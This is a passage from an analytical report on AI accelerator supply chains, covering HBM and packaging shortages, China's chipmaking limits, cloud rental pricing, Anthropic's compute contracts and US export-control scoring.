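Nobody publishes a reliable count of the stacks the world makes in a year. The best public figures are Micron's estimates of the total market in dollars, which Epoch AI uses. They are $18 billion for 2024 and $35 billion for 2025. Converting dollars to stacks requires a price per stack, but manufacturers keep contract prices secret, so the table shows three assumed prices.

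| Assumed price per GiB | World output in 2025 (24 GiB stacks) | Share needed for one million Ironwoods |
|---|---|---|
| $10 | 146 million | 5% |
| $15 | 97 million | 8% |
| $20 | 73 million | 11% |

One pod needs about 0.1% of the year's output at the highest of these prices and less at the others, so one manufacturer could supply a few pods from a small part of its production. But Anthropic committed in 2025 to using up to a million TPUs. If it used a million and they were all Ironwoods, they would take about 5% to 11% of a year's world supply.

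OpenAI's 10-gigawatt agreement with Broadcom is larger still. It would cover about seven million chips under the power assumption used earlier. Assuming six HBM stacks per chip, OpenAI would need 42 million stacks, or 43% of the 2025 output at the middle price. The deliveries will take years and HBM output is growing, so the order is not impossible, but there is no spare HBM capacity to meet it.

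These figures also mean that a buyer could hardly assemble a very large fleet without the memory makers noticing, because a million-chip order would be a large share of their sales even if it came through a design partner.

### Who gets the scarce supply?

Raising prices does little to ease a packaging shortage because packaging is a small part of an accelerator's total cost. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase* covers a possible rise that, based on Epoch AI's cost shares, would add only about 3% to an average accelerator's component cost. Few AI companies would cancel an order over that. Wei also said that TSMC wouldn't suddenly charge four or five times as much, since its customers couldn't survive that. TSMC therefore has to decide how much each customer gets, which the industry calls allocation.

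Customers' forecasts are an unreliable guide to total demand. If the market will need 10 million chips next year and three companies each honestly expect to win half of it, together they will ask TSMC for 15 million. Wei said he believes his customers tell him the truth, but that "all the truth together is not a truth". To make its own estimate, TSMC also talks to the cloud companies that will buy or use the chips and checks whether their data centres will be ready.

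A customer can improve its chances of getting chips made by taking on some of the supplier's risk. A factory built for one customer's chips may stand idle if that customer cancels. The customer can cover this risk by paying in advance or by signing a contract to pay for a fixed quantity even if it no longer wants the chips. In November 2025 Nvidia reported about $50 billion of commitments for inventory and manufacturing capacity. A hyperscaler can afford similar commitments, but a startup can't, and a new chip team may not want to make them before it knows that its chip works.

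Nvidia also has the advantage that if a customer cancels, it can sell the same chips to someone else. If a company with a custom accelerator for internal use overestimates how many it needs, it is left with chips that nobody else can run. This makes a large order riskier for the company and less certain for TSMC.

Custom accelerators and Nvidia's GPUs compete for the same wafers, packaging lines and HBM, so in the short run a successful custom chip mostly changes who gets computing power and adds little to the total. Chen reports that Amazon's chip unit, Annapurna, obtained more 3nm capacity in 2026 after expanding its range of AI chips. *TSMC packaging shift could boost AMD CoWoS share and trim Nvidia's allocation* (Yang, 2026) cites a Morgan Stanley forecast that Nvidia's share of CoWoS packaging will shrink in 2027 as AMD's grows. Nvidia could still get more chips if total capacity grows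 enough.

A designer also needs a chip's parts to arrive on time. Epoch AI assumes in its model that a foundry makes the processor dies about 16 weeks before a chip ships and that packaging begins about eight weeks before shipping. The HBM has to arrive by the start of packaging. If it is a month late, the designer has to store the finished dies for a month and may lose its place on the packaging line to another customer.

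### Electricity and grid connections

Once the chips arrive, they need power. Anthropic and Google expected the million-TPU agreement to bring well over a gigawatt of capacity into operation in 2026. Drawing one gigawatt continuously uses 8.8 terawatt-hours a year, nearly 2% of the 485 terawatt-hours that the world's data centres used in 2025.

Patel and Singh cite the International Energy Agency's projection that data centres will use about 950 terawatt-hours in 2030, which would raise their average power use from 55 gigawatts to 108. The equipment covered by OpenAI's agreement with Broadcom would account for almost a fifth of that increase if it ran continuously.

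Each site depends on its local utility and grid operator for power, so no single company controls the supply as TSMC controls that of advanced wafers. A new high-voltage connection can take several years in a crowded area. A company can sometimes avoid the wait by choosing a remote site or generating its own power, but turbines and transformers also have waiting lists.

A chip is a wasted investment if there is no power to run it. If it sits in a warehouse for six months, it loses a twelfth of a six-year working life, and newer chips may be doing the same work more cheaply by the time it starts. TSMC therefore looks at its customers' data centres. 张 reports that it sent its own teams to the United States to check construction and power supplies, and that they were satisfied with what they found. For commercial reasons, TSMC has collected much of what a government would want to know about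 who will soon have a great deal of computing power.

### China's attempt to build its own

Export controls have cut Chinese companies off from most of these suppliers. The companies can't legally buy ASML's EUV machines, and since late 2024 the United States has also restricted sales of HBM to China. China is therefore a test of how far a country can get without these suppliers.

Huawei's Ascend chips are the best-known Chinese accelerators. Huawei uses them in its own cloud and also sells them, so they are partly merchant chips. Cambricon is Huawei's main domestic rival, and smaller companies such as MetaX and Iluvatar CoreX also sell AI chips.

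SMIC, China's most advanced foundry, prints its finest circuits with deep-ultraviolet (DUV) machines. The light's wavelength is too long to print the pattern in one exposure, so SMIC builds up a single layer from several exposures, each aligned with the last to within a few nanometres. Every extra step takes machine time and can introduce defects, which lower the yield (the share of dies that work).

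The Financial Times reported in February 2025 that the yield on Huawei's AI chips had risen from about 20% to nearly 40% in a year. Each Ascend 910C, Huawei's main AI chip of 2025, contains two processor dies. If a wafer holds 80 dies, an assumed number, yield affects output like this:

| Yield | Working dies per wafer | Ascend 910Cs per wafer |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 16 | 8 |
| 40% | 32 | 16 |
| 60% | 48 | 24 |

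Doubling the yield, the share of manufactured chips that work, doubles the number of working chips without any new machines, so yield matters at least as much as the number of factories.

Estimates of Huawei's total output vary widely. Jeffrey Kessler, the American official in charge of export controls, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. In September 2025 unnamed sources told Bloomberg that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 Ascend 910Cs in 2026, roughly double the 2025 number, which implies about 300,000 for 2025. They also said it might make up to 1.6 million dies in 2026 for the whole Ascend range, enough for 800,000 chips if Huawei used all the dies in pairs. The 2026 figures are plans, which Huawei may have missed or exceeded.

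In peak speed, 600,000 Ascend 910Cs equal about 200,000 Ironwoods, and 800,000 equal about 270,000. Huawei's planned output for the year would therefore have about a fifth to a quarter of the computing power of the TPU fleet that Anthropic alone arranged to use.

Even those numbers may overstate China's manufacturing capacity, and they are poor evidence of what SMIC could make, because Huawei also had dies made by TSMC. In March 2025 the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, reported that Huawei had obtained more than two million Ascend dies from TSMC through intermediaries. That is enough for about a million 910Cs, more than Huawei made in 2025 by either estimate. When the research firm TechInsights took some of the chips apart, it found TSMC's dies and memory from Samsung and SK Hynix.

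### China's memory problem

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) has become a more serious obstacle than processors. In September 2025 SemiAnalysis predicted that CXMT, China's leading HBM maker, would produce about two million stacks in 2026, enough for 250,000 Ascend 910Cs at eight stacks per chip. That prediction looks too optimistic. *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) reports that no Chinese manufacturer was making HBM in volume by late November. Huawei sells chips with what it calls its own HBM, but has not named the company that makes it.

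Peddie (2026), in *Huawei claims it has designed its way around HBM*, adds that in early December Huawei presented a future chip, the Ascend 960DT, to possible customers and asked them to supply their own HBM. A chipmaker with enough memory would have little reason to ask this. Huawei's customers would have to use old stocks or buy from foreign manufacturers, whose sales the controls restrict.

The shortage is also raising prices. According to CNews' *Китай в полтора раза поднял цены на чипы для ИИ* (2026), Chinese companies raised the prices of new AI chips by up to 50% within two months as memory from international manufacturers became more expensive. Foreign memory prices matter to these companies largely because not all the memory in their accelerators is made in China.

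Huawei is trying to get around the problem through design. Peddie reports that its researchers will describe a new kind of HBM at a conference in February 2027. It has a 4,096-bit interface, twice as wide as that of HBM4, the current standard. A wider interface can make up for slower memory:

```
bandwidth = width in bits × speed of each wire ÷ 8

HBM4:             2,048 × 8 billion bits per second ÷ 8 = 2,048 GB/s
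Huawei's design:  4,096 × 4 billion bits per second ÷ 8 = 2,048 GB/s
```

The second wire speed is assumed, to show that each wire could run at half the speed for the same result. The hard part is making that many connections. Huawei's design joins five layers by hybrid bonding, which presses the layers' copper contacts directly together, and a speck of dust can spoil a bond. A conference paper can show that the design works in a laboratory, but Huawei would still need a factory able to make millions of stacks at a reasonable yield.

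### Larger clusters of weaker chips

Huawei also makes up for slower chips by connecting more of them. Its CloudMatrix 384 joins 384 Ascend 910Cs with optical links so that they work as one machine. SemiAnalysis compared it in April 2025 with Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, a rack of 72 GPUs:

| | CloudMatrix 384 | GB200 NVL72 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 384 | 72 | 5.3 |
| Peak BF16 speed (PFLOP/s) | 300 | 180 | 1.7 |
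| Power (kilowatts) | 559 | 145 | 3.9 |
| HBM stacks | 3,072 | 576 | 5.3 |

Huawei's system was 1.7 times as fast as Nvidia's but needed almost four times as much power. China can supply that power, since it generates more than twice as much electricity as the United States and builds power plants quickly. Memory is a bigger problem, because larger clusters use more memory stacks, the component that China finds hardest to obtain. Huawei's system used 5.3 times as many stacks as Nvidia's, although its older stacks each held less data.

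In 2025 Huawei announced a still larger cluster, the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, with 8,192 newer chips, planned for the end of 2026. Its 8-bit speed is 8 × 10¹⁸ operations per second, compared with 42.5 × 10¹⁸ for Google's Ironwood pod, so it has 19% of the speed with 89% as many chips. Huawei could connect several clusters, as Google does with its pods, but it would need about five to match one Ironwood pod, and the chips for them are scarce.

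### Did the controls hold China back or spur it on?

Supporters of the controls point to how many chips China can produce. Without EUV, SMIC can't follow TSMC to 2nm at a competitive cost, and without enough HBM, Huawei can't turn all its dies into finished chips. The gap may widen even as China improves, because its competitors are improving too. TSMC, for example, plans to start volume production of the generation after 2nm in 2028.

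Critics reply that the controls gave Chinese chipmakers a protected home market. Deng (2026) reports in *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China's AI chip market* that the two companies are set to dominate sales of AI server chips as Nvidia retreats. Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market* relays a similar forecast from analysts. Before the controls, Chinese internet companies had little reason to accept slower chips and immature software. Now many have to, and their orders fund the chipmakers' next designs.

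Both accounts can be true, since one concerns how far behind China is and the other how fast it is advancing. Market share doesn't help much in deciding between them. In a hypothetical example, Chinese companies buy two million accelerators one year, of which 800,000 are domestic. The next year, imports fall to 100,000 while domestic output rises to 900,000. The domestic share jumps from 40% to 90%, but domestic production has grown by only an eighth, and the country gets half as many new chips as the year before.

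Better evidence would be the total computing power of the accelerators China makes with its own dies and memory. If this grew faster than TSMC's output for several years, the controls would have failed to preserve the gap. Teardowns can show where the parts came from. The critics' case would also be stronger if SMIC's yield kept rising, or if chips on general sale used HBM from CXMT. It would be weaker if Huawei repeatedly announced products that it couldn't supply with memory.

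It is harder to show that the controls sped up growth. China adopted a national plan for self-sufficiency in chips in 2015, seven years before the main American rules, so part of the growth would have happened anyway. Revenue is also a poor guide. CXMT and the flash-memory maker YMTC had a record year in 2026, but so did memory companies in other countries, because prices rose worldwide. Letting Chinese companies buy Nvidia's chips freely again would be a more direct test, although Beijing's pressure on them to buy domestic chips would distort the result.

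Evidence from late 2026 points more to a lasting gap in quantity than to a successful escape from export controls. Chinese chipmakers clearly have the customers, but they have not yet shown that they can make the memory their chips need. Until they do, more orders will mostly mean longer waits and higher prices.

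## Who can buy or rent these chips, and on what terms?

Customers can get computing power from a custom accelerator in four ways, which differ in how much of the machine they control and how long they have to keep paying.

| Form of access | What the customer controls | Usual commitment |
|---|---|---|
| Using a model through its maker's service | What it asks the model | None; it pays per token |
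| Renting chips by the hour | The software on the chips | None, or a few days |
| Reserving capacity | The software, on a guaranteed number of chips | One to ten years |
| Buying or leasing machines | The hardware itself | The full price, or years of rent |

Most people use these chips only indirectly, through AI models that run on them. A company that sends questions to Anthropic's Claude pays for the tokens and normally doesn't learn which chip produced the answers. Anthropic says more than 100,000 customers run Claude through Amazon's cloud alone.

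A customer that rents chips can run its own programs on them and even train a model from scratch. But cloud companies limit how many chips each customer may use and sometimes have none free, so anyone who needs thousands at once has to reserve them. A customer that buys chips has the most control, but also has to find a building, electricity and engineers.

### What an hour costs

Google and Amazon publish prices for ordinary customers. The table uses US list prices from 2025, so it is a better guide to how the chips compare than to what they cost in December 2026. Amazon's prices are for blocks of time, from a day to about six months, that customers book and pay for in advance.

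| Chip and terms | Price per chip-hour | Peak BF16 speed (TFLOP/s) | Price of 1,000 TFLOP/s for an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Trillium, no commitment | $2.70 | 918 | $2.94 |
| Google Trillium, one year | $1.89 | 918 | $2.06 |
| Google Trillium, three years | $1.22 | 918 | $1.33 |
| Amazon Trainium2, short block | $2.24 | 667 | $3.36 |
| Nvidia H200 from Amazon, short block | $4.33 | 989 | $4.38 |

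At these prices, Trainium2 offered 30% more peak speed per dollar than the H200. That is the bottom of the 30–40% range Amazon advertises, so Amazon's claim could be based on list prices and peak speeds alone. Memory bandwidth matters more for producing text, and Trainium2 offered about 17% more of it per dollar. In January 2026 Amazon raised its price for H200 blocks by about 15%, and that change alone improved Trainium2's relative performance per dollar.

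A three-year commitment cut the price of a Trillium by 55%, but the customer then pays for every hour, including those when the chip is idle. The commitment therefore saves money only if the customer uses the chip enough:

```
break-even use = committed price ÷ hourly price
               = $1.22 ÷ $2.70
               = 45% of the time
```

A laboratory that runs its chips day and night easily passes that threshold, but a start-up that trains a model for two weeks every few months doesn't. The start-up also risks paying for an old chip long after better ones have appeared.

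Very large customers negotiate in private, but they too pay more for short commitments. In the third quarter of 2026 Anthropic spent $5.0 billion on short-term computing, which it said cost "significantly more than comparable compute" under its multi-year contracts. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) lists this spending as one of the two main reasons for the company's operating loss that quarter.

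When Anthropic prepared to sell shares to the public, it had to publish many of its contracts, but it blacked out the price of each pod of chips (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*). As a result, nobody outside these deals can say whether TPUs, Trainium or Nvidia's GPUs cost a large buyer the least.

### How TPUs left Google's data centres

Google had rented out TPUs for eight years before it delivered any to a customer's own data centre. In April 2026 its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said the company would consider selling them to AI laboratories, financial firms and users of scientific supercomputers. Three months later Anat Ashkenazi, finance chief of Google's parent company Alphabet, said Google had made the first deliveries in the second quarter, but she didn't name the customers. *Google is selling TPUs so enterprises can run AI on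 premises* (Ghoshal, 2026) reports that Alphabet had begun to record a small amount of revenue from these orders and expected more in 2027.

By December several other arrangements had followed, some of them much firmer than others:

| Arrangement | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Deliveries to customers' data centres | Confirmed by Alphabet |
| TPUs serving models at Meta | In production since at least October |
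| TPUs in Oracle's cloud | Announced; installation starts in 2027 |
| Sales through Crux AI | Agreed |
| Purchase by OpenAI | Reported by one unnamed source |

Meta's use of TPUs is the best evidence that they can work for a demanding outside user, because Meta can compare them with its own accelerators and its many Nvidia ones. Tom's Hardware's *Google’s TPUs for AI workloads now run in Meta's data centers* describes how Meta serves models on TPUs with a PyTorch version of SGLang, a widely used program for running language models. Earlier versions of SGLang needed JAX to use a TPU.

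Oracle will be the first hyperscaler other than Google to offer TPUs. *Oracle brings Google's TPUs to its cloud, adds ChatGPT integrations* (Deutscher, 2026) explains that Google's own links and optical switches will connect the chips to each other, while Oracle's network will connect them to the rest of the data centre. Oracle is therefore installing a large part of Google's system along with the processors. The companies have not disclosed capacity, prices or which TPUs Oracle will get, according to *Google Plans to Bring Its TPU Chips to Oracle Cloud in 2027* (EconoTimes, 2026).

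Oracle also plans to install OpenAI's Jalapeño chips, but other customers may not be able to rent them, since OpenAI is a huge Oracle customer and may be the only user.

The report about OpenAI has the weakest evidence of the five. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Plans to Buy Google's Chips as Part of Its AI Build-Out* (2026) relies on one person familiar with the discussions, who said the final terms weren't yet known. OpenAI and Google declined to comment. A purchase would make sense, because OpenAI is short of computing power and most of its own chips aren't due until late 2027, but the companies could still fail to agree.

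Amin Vahdat, Google's chief technologist for AI infrastructure, said at a conference in New York in December that Google won't be the only distributor of TPUs and will sign more agreements like those with Oracle and Crux AI, a company backed by the investment firm Blackstone. 金融界's *谷歌AI基础设施首席技术官否认对外出售TPU是落后原因，称将签更多这类分销合作* (2026) reports his remarks, though it dates the first deliveries to 2025, a year earlier than Alphabet does.

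Google doesn't publish separate figures for its TPU business, but in September the head of its cloud division, Thomas Kurian, said it was twice the size of the nearest hyperscaler's (ServerNews, *Google опережает ближайшего конкурента по продажам ИИ-ускорителей вдвое*, 2026). The obvious rival is Amazon, whose custom chips were bringing in more than $25 billion a year by July (Chen, *AWS chip business passes US$25 billion run rate*, 2026). Twice that would be more than $50 billion a year, or about half of what Google's whole cloud division was earning at the time. Kurian may have compared only AI chips, or counted orders that Google hadn't yet filled, so we can't tell from his claim how much Google earns from TPUs.

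Selling TPUs changes what a government can control. Rules on chip transfers now cover TPUs delivered to Meta or Oracle, but Google can no longer simply unplug a chip once it is in another company's building.

### Is Trainium following?

Amazon is about a year and a half behind Google in selling its chips outside its own cloud. In June 2026 Peter DeSantis, who runs its chip design, said at a conference in Paris that Amazon was negotiating to sell them to other companies' data centres. He did not name the potential buyers but mentioned growing demand outside the United States for locally controlled computing, according to ServerNews' *Amazon начала переговоры о продаже своих ИИ-ускорителей Trainium сторонним ЦОД* (2026).

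Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, said only that summer that there was a "real chance" of outside sales. TechSpot's *Amazon will sell its Trainium AI chips directly to customers* (2026) reports that he confirmed the plan on the company's October earnings call, with sales to start in late 2027.

Amazon is already testing Trainium in data centres that it doesn't operate. EconoTimes' *Amazon Tests Trainium in Third-Party Data Centers Ahead of Systems Rollout* (2026) reports that customers will get complete systems rather than separate chips. This suits Trainium because the chips depend on Amazon's own network and software. Amazon has not announced prices, customers or specifications, according to EconoTimes' *Amazon Plans to Make Trainium Available Beyond AWS in Late 2027* (2026), so for now customers still rent Trainium.

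### Anthropic's contracts

Anthropic is the largest known outside user of both TPUs and Trainium. It isn't a typical customer, but its prospectus and the contracts filed with it are the clearest evidence of what access at this scale involves.

In April 2026 Anthropic was already using more than a million Trainium2 chips. It then agreed to spend more than $100 billion over ten years on Amazon's technology, and Amazon agreed to provide up to five gigawatts of new capacity. The agreement covers Trainium2 through Trainium4, with an option on later generations. Anthropic expected nearly one gigawatt of Trainium2 and Trainium3 capacity to be running by the end of 2026.

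In the filings, these round numbers become minimum payments. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) gives the figures and the average per year.

| Supplier | Minimum | Period | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | $16.5 billion |
| Amazon | $110.0 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | $11.0 billion |
| Microsoft | $44.9 billion | November 2026 to June 2033 | $6.7 billion |

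Anthropic owes this money whether or not it uses the capacity. The Google and Amazon contracts each have a true-up, a final payment that covers any shortfall. If Anthropic has bought only $100 billion of Amazon's services by April 2036, it will have to pay another $10 billion. Anthropic can leave these contracts if the supplier seriously breaches them and doesn't fix the breach. It can also cancel any part of Microsoft's capacity that Microsoft fails to deliver.

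The $110 billion minimum payment to Amazon is less than the full price of the capacity. Spread evenly over ten years and five gigawatts, it comes to $2.2 billion per gigawatt each year. Assuming, for illustration, that a gigawatt runs about a million chips, that is 25 cents per chip-hour, about a ninth of the 2025 list price for Trainium2. A discount that large is unlikely. Amazon will deliver the capacity gradually, and the minimum probably covers only part of what Anthropic may eventually use.

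Anthropic gets its TPUs through Google, which rents them out in its cloud, and Broadcom, which leases hardware to an Anthropic subsidiary. Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* describes an agreement with both companies for five gigawatts of next-generation TPUs, and InterCapital's *Meet the father of Claude* puts Broadcom's supply at about 3.5 gigawatts. These figures may overlap, so adding them could count the same chips twice.

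Broadcom is also lending Anthropic the rent. Instead of cash, it will accept up to $42 billion in notes, which are promises to pay later. They carry 9% interest, or 13% if Anthropic is in breach of the agreement. Anthropic doesn't pay the interest each quarter but adds it to the debt, which therefore grows:

```
$1 billion × (1 + 0.09 ÷ 4)^20 = $1.56 billion after five years
```

This lets Anthropic use the chips before they have brought in any money, but it makes them much more expensive if Anthropic is slow to repay.

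### How much has Anthropic promised in total?

Published totals for Anthropic's compute deals range from $542 billion to $895 billion, partly because they count different things and partly because Anthropic kept signing contracts. In October, Forlini calculated $542–567 billion from the first public prospectus by adding $417 billion of signed deals to $125–150 billion of capacity that starts between 2028 and 2031. Sean identifies the later capacity as additional TPUs, which Anthropic leaves out of its table of obligations. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reached as much as $750 billion from the same prospectus by including chip leases.

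A week later Anthropic amended the prospectus and gave its own total of about $895.4 billion for purchases and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. This is the best figure for the commitments it had signed by early November.

Anthropic's computing and infrastructure costs grew by about 77% between the second and third quarters of 2026, to $9.9 billion, while its revenue grew by about 47%, to $17.0 billion. Another $69.8 billion of commitments falls due in the 12 months after September, slightly more than four times the third quarter's revenue. Anthropic had $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments, so it could cover these commitments for a while even if sales stopped growing.

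Anthropic's customers have made much weaker commitments, and Kahn notes that many can reduce their use or leave with little or no notice. If revenue fell 30% from its third-quarter level and computing costs stayed the same, those costs would rise from 58% of revenue to 83%. Anthropic is trying to reduce this risk by offering cheaper tokens to business customers that commit to a minimum spend over several years.

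### Suppliers that are also rivals

Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell AI products that compete with Claude. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that they might "prioritize their own compute needs". They can also see how much computing Anthropic buys and may learn enough about its business to help their own.

The warning doesn't show that any supplier has done this, because companies list almost every conceivable risk in a prospectus, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits. But Google's statements make the warning more credible. Pichai told investors in July that the company's first priority was to allocate itself "what we need to compete at the frontier", and that it would expand TPU sales as far as that allowed.

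The contracts protect Anthropic's money better than its access to chips. If Microsoft delivers late, Anthropic can cancel the missing part and pay nothing for it, but every other supplier may be sold out. Anthropic could also lose the capacity it rents from Elon Musk's SpaceX, which owns a rival AI developer. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* describes a contract worth $1.25 billion a month for capacity in two clusters until May 2029, and InterCapital reports that either side can leave it with 90 days' notice. Later agreements raised the possible total with SpaceX to $120.5 billion. The clusters use Nvidia's merchant chips, but Anthropic can still lose access to them because a competitor owns them.

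Anthropic's main response is to spread its work across several suppliers and types of chip. An analyst quoted in Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* thinks this gives it more room for error than a smaller laboratory has. The analyst also distinguishes capacity a company has contracted for from capacity that has power and permits.

Anthropic is also arranging its own sites, called Anthropic Direct. Outside partners will find the land, power and buildings and manage the data centres. Anthropic will lease computing hardware for five years, at a total rent of $125.2 billion before interest. Forlini reports that Anthropic expects these sites to take a growing share of its investment and to save money in the long run.

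A rival cloud company could not reassign the machines at these sites to its own researchers. But Anthropic would still rely on Broadcom for hardware and, wherever it used TPUs, on Google for the next chip design. Anthropic Direct therefore reduces Anthropic's dependence on rivals' data centres more than its dependence on their chips.

### Why fund and sell to a competitor?

Amazon's contract with Anthropic guarantees it a customer for a very large investment. The $110 billion minimum equals about 19% of the $578 billion in unfilled orders that its cloud division had at the end of September. The order also spreads the cost of designing Trainium over many more chips.

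Amazon gains engineering knowledge too, because a customer that trains leading models finds faults and missing features that ordinary workloads might never reveal. Jassy has attributed Anthropic's ten-year commitment to "the progress we've made together on custom silicon." Other companies are also more willing to try a chip that Claude already runs on.

Amazon and Google supply chips to Anthropic and own part of it, even though its Claude models compete with their own. Amazon had invested $8 billion in Anthropic before April 2026, then added $5 billion and offered up to $20 billion more. If Claude takes customers from either company's models, that company loses sales but earns cloud revenue, and its Anthropic shares become more valuable. According to Rijo's account of the contracts, Amazon's later payments depend on how much capacity Anthropic takes, while Google can tie $30 billion of its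 funding to Anthropic's revenue.

Critics call such arrangements circular because a supplier gives its customer money that comes back as sales. They are partly right, but Amazon's new investment of up to $25 billion is less than a quarter of the $110 billion Anthropic owes it, so most of the money has to come from Anthropic's customers and other investors. The greater danger for Amazon is that a collapse in demand for Claude could leave it with both shares that had lost much of their value and chips that its largest user could no longer pay for.

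Investing doesn't give the suppliers much formal control. According to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), its business partners mostly hold non-voting shares, and Amazon has agreed to keep its stake to at most 12%. The suppliers' influence comes from deciding when chips arrive and on what terms they will provide more money.

Selling TPUs can leave Google's own researchers with less computing power, but it doesn't always. Oracle and other resellers have their own sites and power supplies, so they can run TPUs that Google might otherwise have had to store. Vahdat has denied that outside sales caused Google to fall behind its competitors and said that keeping Google's research at the frontier comes first, though he has an obvious interest in saying so.

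Power also explains why suppliers like long contracts. Vahdat said Google has to forecast demand two to four years ahead, and would be much better off planning only 12 to 18 months ahead. A customer that promises to pay until 2033 takes over some of the risk that the forecast is wrong.

### Who holds the world's AI computing power?

Google held more AI computing power than any other company at the end of 2025, mostly because of its TPUs. Microsoft, Meta and Amazon were the next three largest owners. These estimates, from Epoch AI, cover data-centre GPUs from Nvidia and AMD, Google's TPUs, and AI chips from Amazon and Huawei.

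Epoch AI adds up different chips by converting each into an equivalent number of Nvidia H100s, according to its peak 8-bit speed. This works reasonably well for training. For producing text, memory bandwidth would be a better basis, and it gives different answers:

| One chip | H100s by 8-bit speed | H100s by memory bandwidth |
|---|---|---|
| Trainium2 | 0.66 | 0.87 |
| Ironwood TPU | 2.33 | 2.18 |

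By this measure, a million Trainium2 chips count as 660,000 H100s for training, but they have as much bandwidth as 870,000 H100s. The measure therefore understates Amazon's capacity for serving relative to Google's.

The estimates leave out Microsoft's Maia and Meta's MTIA chips because those companies have made far fewer than Google and Amazon. This omission made little difference in 2025, but it will grow if Meta deploys its new chips as planned. The data also stop before Google began delivering TPUs to customers, so they don't show how many it has delivered.

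Ownership figures also don't show who uses the chips, which is a more important limitation for governance. Amazon owns the million Trainium2 chips that Anthropic used, so a ranking of owners lists them all under Amazon. A government that wanted to know who could train a dangerous model would need the rental contracts as well as the ownership figures.

Two customers hold most of the signed contracts to rent AI computing, according to one website's tally. AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion in Signed AI* (2026) attributes $730.4 billion of contracts to OpenAI and $671.5 billion to Anthropic, with Microsoft a distant third at $70.9 billion. The tally counts some contracts at their upper limit. It also excludes the data centres that Google, Meta and others build for themselves, so the two laboratories' share of all future computing will be far below 89%.

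Even public companies' filings don't list all of these contracts. *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compared Anthropic's November prospectus with its partners' filings and found 18 relationships, only four of which were named by both sides. For example, the cloud company Akamai disclosed a commitment of about $11.6 billion from Anthropic, but Anthropic's prospectus doesn't mention Akamai. OpenAI hasn't published a prospectus, so outsiders know even less about its terms.

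### Start-ups

A start-up can rent the same kinds of chip as Anthropic, though in much smaller numbers. At the 2025 price without a commitment, $1 million paid for about 370,000 hours on a Trillium TPU, or 1,000 chips for 15 days. At 40% utilisation they would perform this many operations:

```
370,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 918 × 10¹² FLOP/s × 0.4
= 4.9 × 10²³ operations
```

That is about 1.5 times what GPT-3 needed in 2020, but only a thirteenth of what Llama 3 70B needed. A well-funded start-up can therefore train a useful specialised model, or adapt an open one for much less, but it can't match the leading laboratories.

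Finding 1,000 chips available at once may be harder than paying for them. Amazon's bookable blocks help because a customer can reserve a cluster for a fixed period without signing up for years. Cloud companies also give credits to start-ups. Google has offered AI start-ups up to $350,000, enough to rent 128 Trilliums for six weeks at the same hourly price. The credits are an inexpensive way to attract customers, since a company that builds its software around TPUs will probably keep renting them.

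### Universities and public programmes

Universities mostly rely on grants of chip time. Google's TPU Research Cloud gives accepted researchers free use of TPUs and expects them to share their results publicly. In November 2024 Amazon announced Build on Trainium, a $110 million programme with a research cluster of up to 40,000 chips. The cluster would be large for any university, but it has less than 4% as many Trainium chips as Anthropic uses.

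Google and Amazon benefit too. Students learn to program their chips, and researchers write kernels and tools that other customers can use, which helps the two companies catch up with Nvidia's software. But each company decides which projects to support and can end its programme, so a research group can't safely plan several years of work around it.

Public programmes depend less directly on one supplier's goodwill, although most of their machines use Nvidia's chips. The US National Science Foundation started a pilot of the National AI Research Resource in January 2024. The pilot gives researchers time on government computers and access to capacity that companies contribute. The European Union's AI Factories offer time on public supercomputers to start-ups, small businesses and scientists.

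The largest public machines are small by the standards of the companies in this market. The table compares the peak BF16 speed of these public machines with that of one Ironwood pod.

| Public machine | Nvidia GH200 chips | Speed compared with one Ironwood pod |
|---|---|---|
| Isambard-AI, United Kingdom | 5,448 | 0.25 |
| JUPITER, Germany | about 24,000 | 1.1 |

Both machines also divide their time among many projects. A university group may get a few hundred chips for some weeks, which is enough to study how models behave or to train small ones, but not to repeat a leading laboratory's training run and check its claims.

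### Smaller states

A government without a chip industry can subsidise access to chips instead of building a large computer. India's national AI programme pays part of the cost of GPUs that private companies supply, and in 2025 it offered them to start-ups and researchers for about 65 rupees an hour, less than a dollar. This spreads a limited budget across many users, but it doesn't increase the number of chips the country's suppliers can obtain.

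A small state that rents TPUs or Trainium from abroad can start quickly and avoid the cost of a data centre, but it depends on a foreign company that may have to obey another government's orders. The alternative is to buy the hardware, and the demand for locally controlled computing that DeSantis described in Paris suggests that some governments or their national companies want to do so. A state with its own TPUs could decide who used them and keep sensitive data at home, but would still need spare parts and software updates from Google.

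A state that wants a few thousand chips would have to compete for deliveries with customers that order a million at a time. It may do better to approach a reseller such as Oracle, or to join neighbouring states in placing a larger order.

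## What can governments and cloud providers control through these chips?

Governments can decide who receives accelerators, and since November 2026 the United States has also restricted how foreign data centres rent them out. A data centre's operator has finer control, because it knows how many chips each customer uses and can cut them off at any time.

### How American export rules score a chip

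The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, decides which chips need an export licence mainly by a score called total processing performance. For Google's Ironwood TPU, the calculation is:

```
score = peak speed in trillions of operations per second × bits per number

Ironwood, 8-bit:     4,614 ×  8 = 36,912
Ironwood, 16-bit:    2,307 × 16 = 36,912
```

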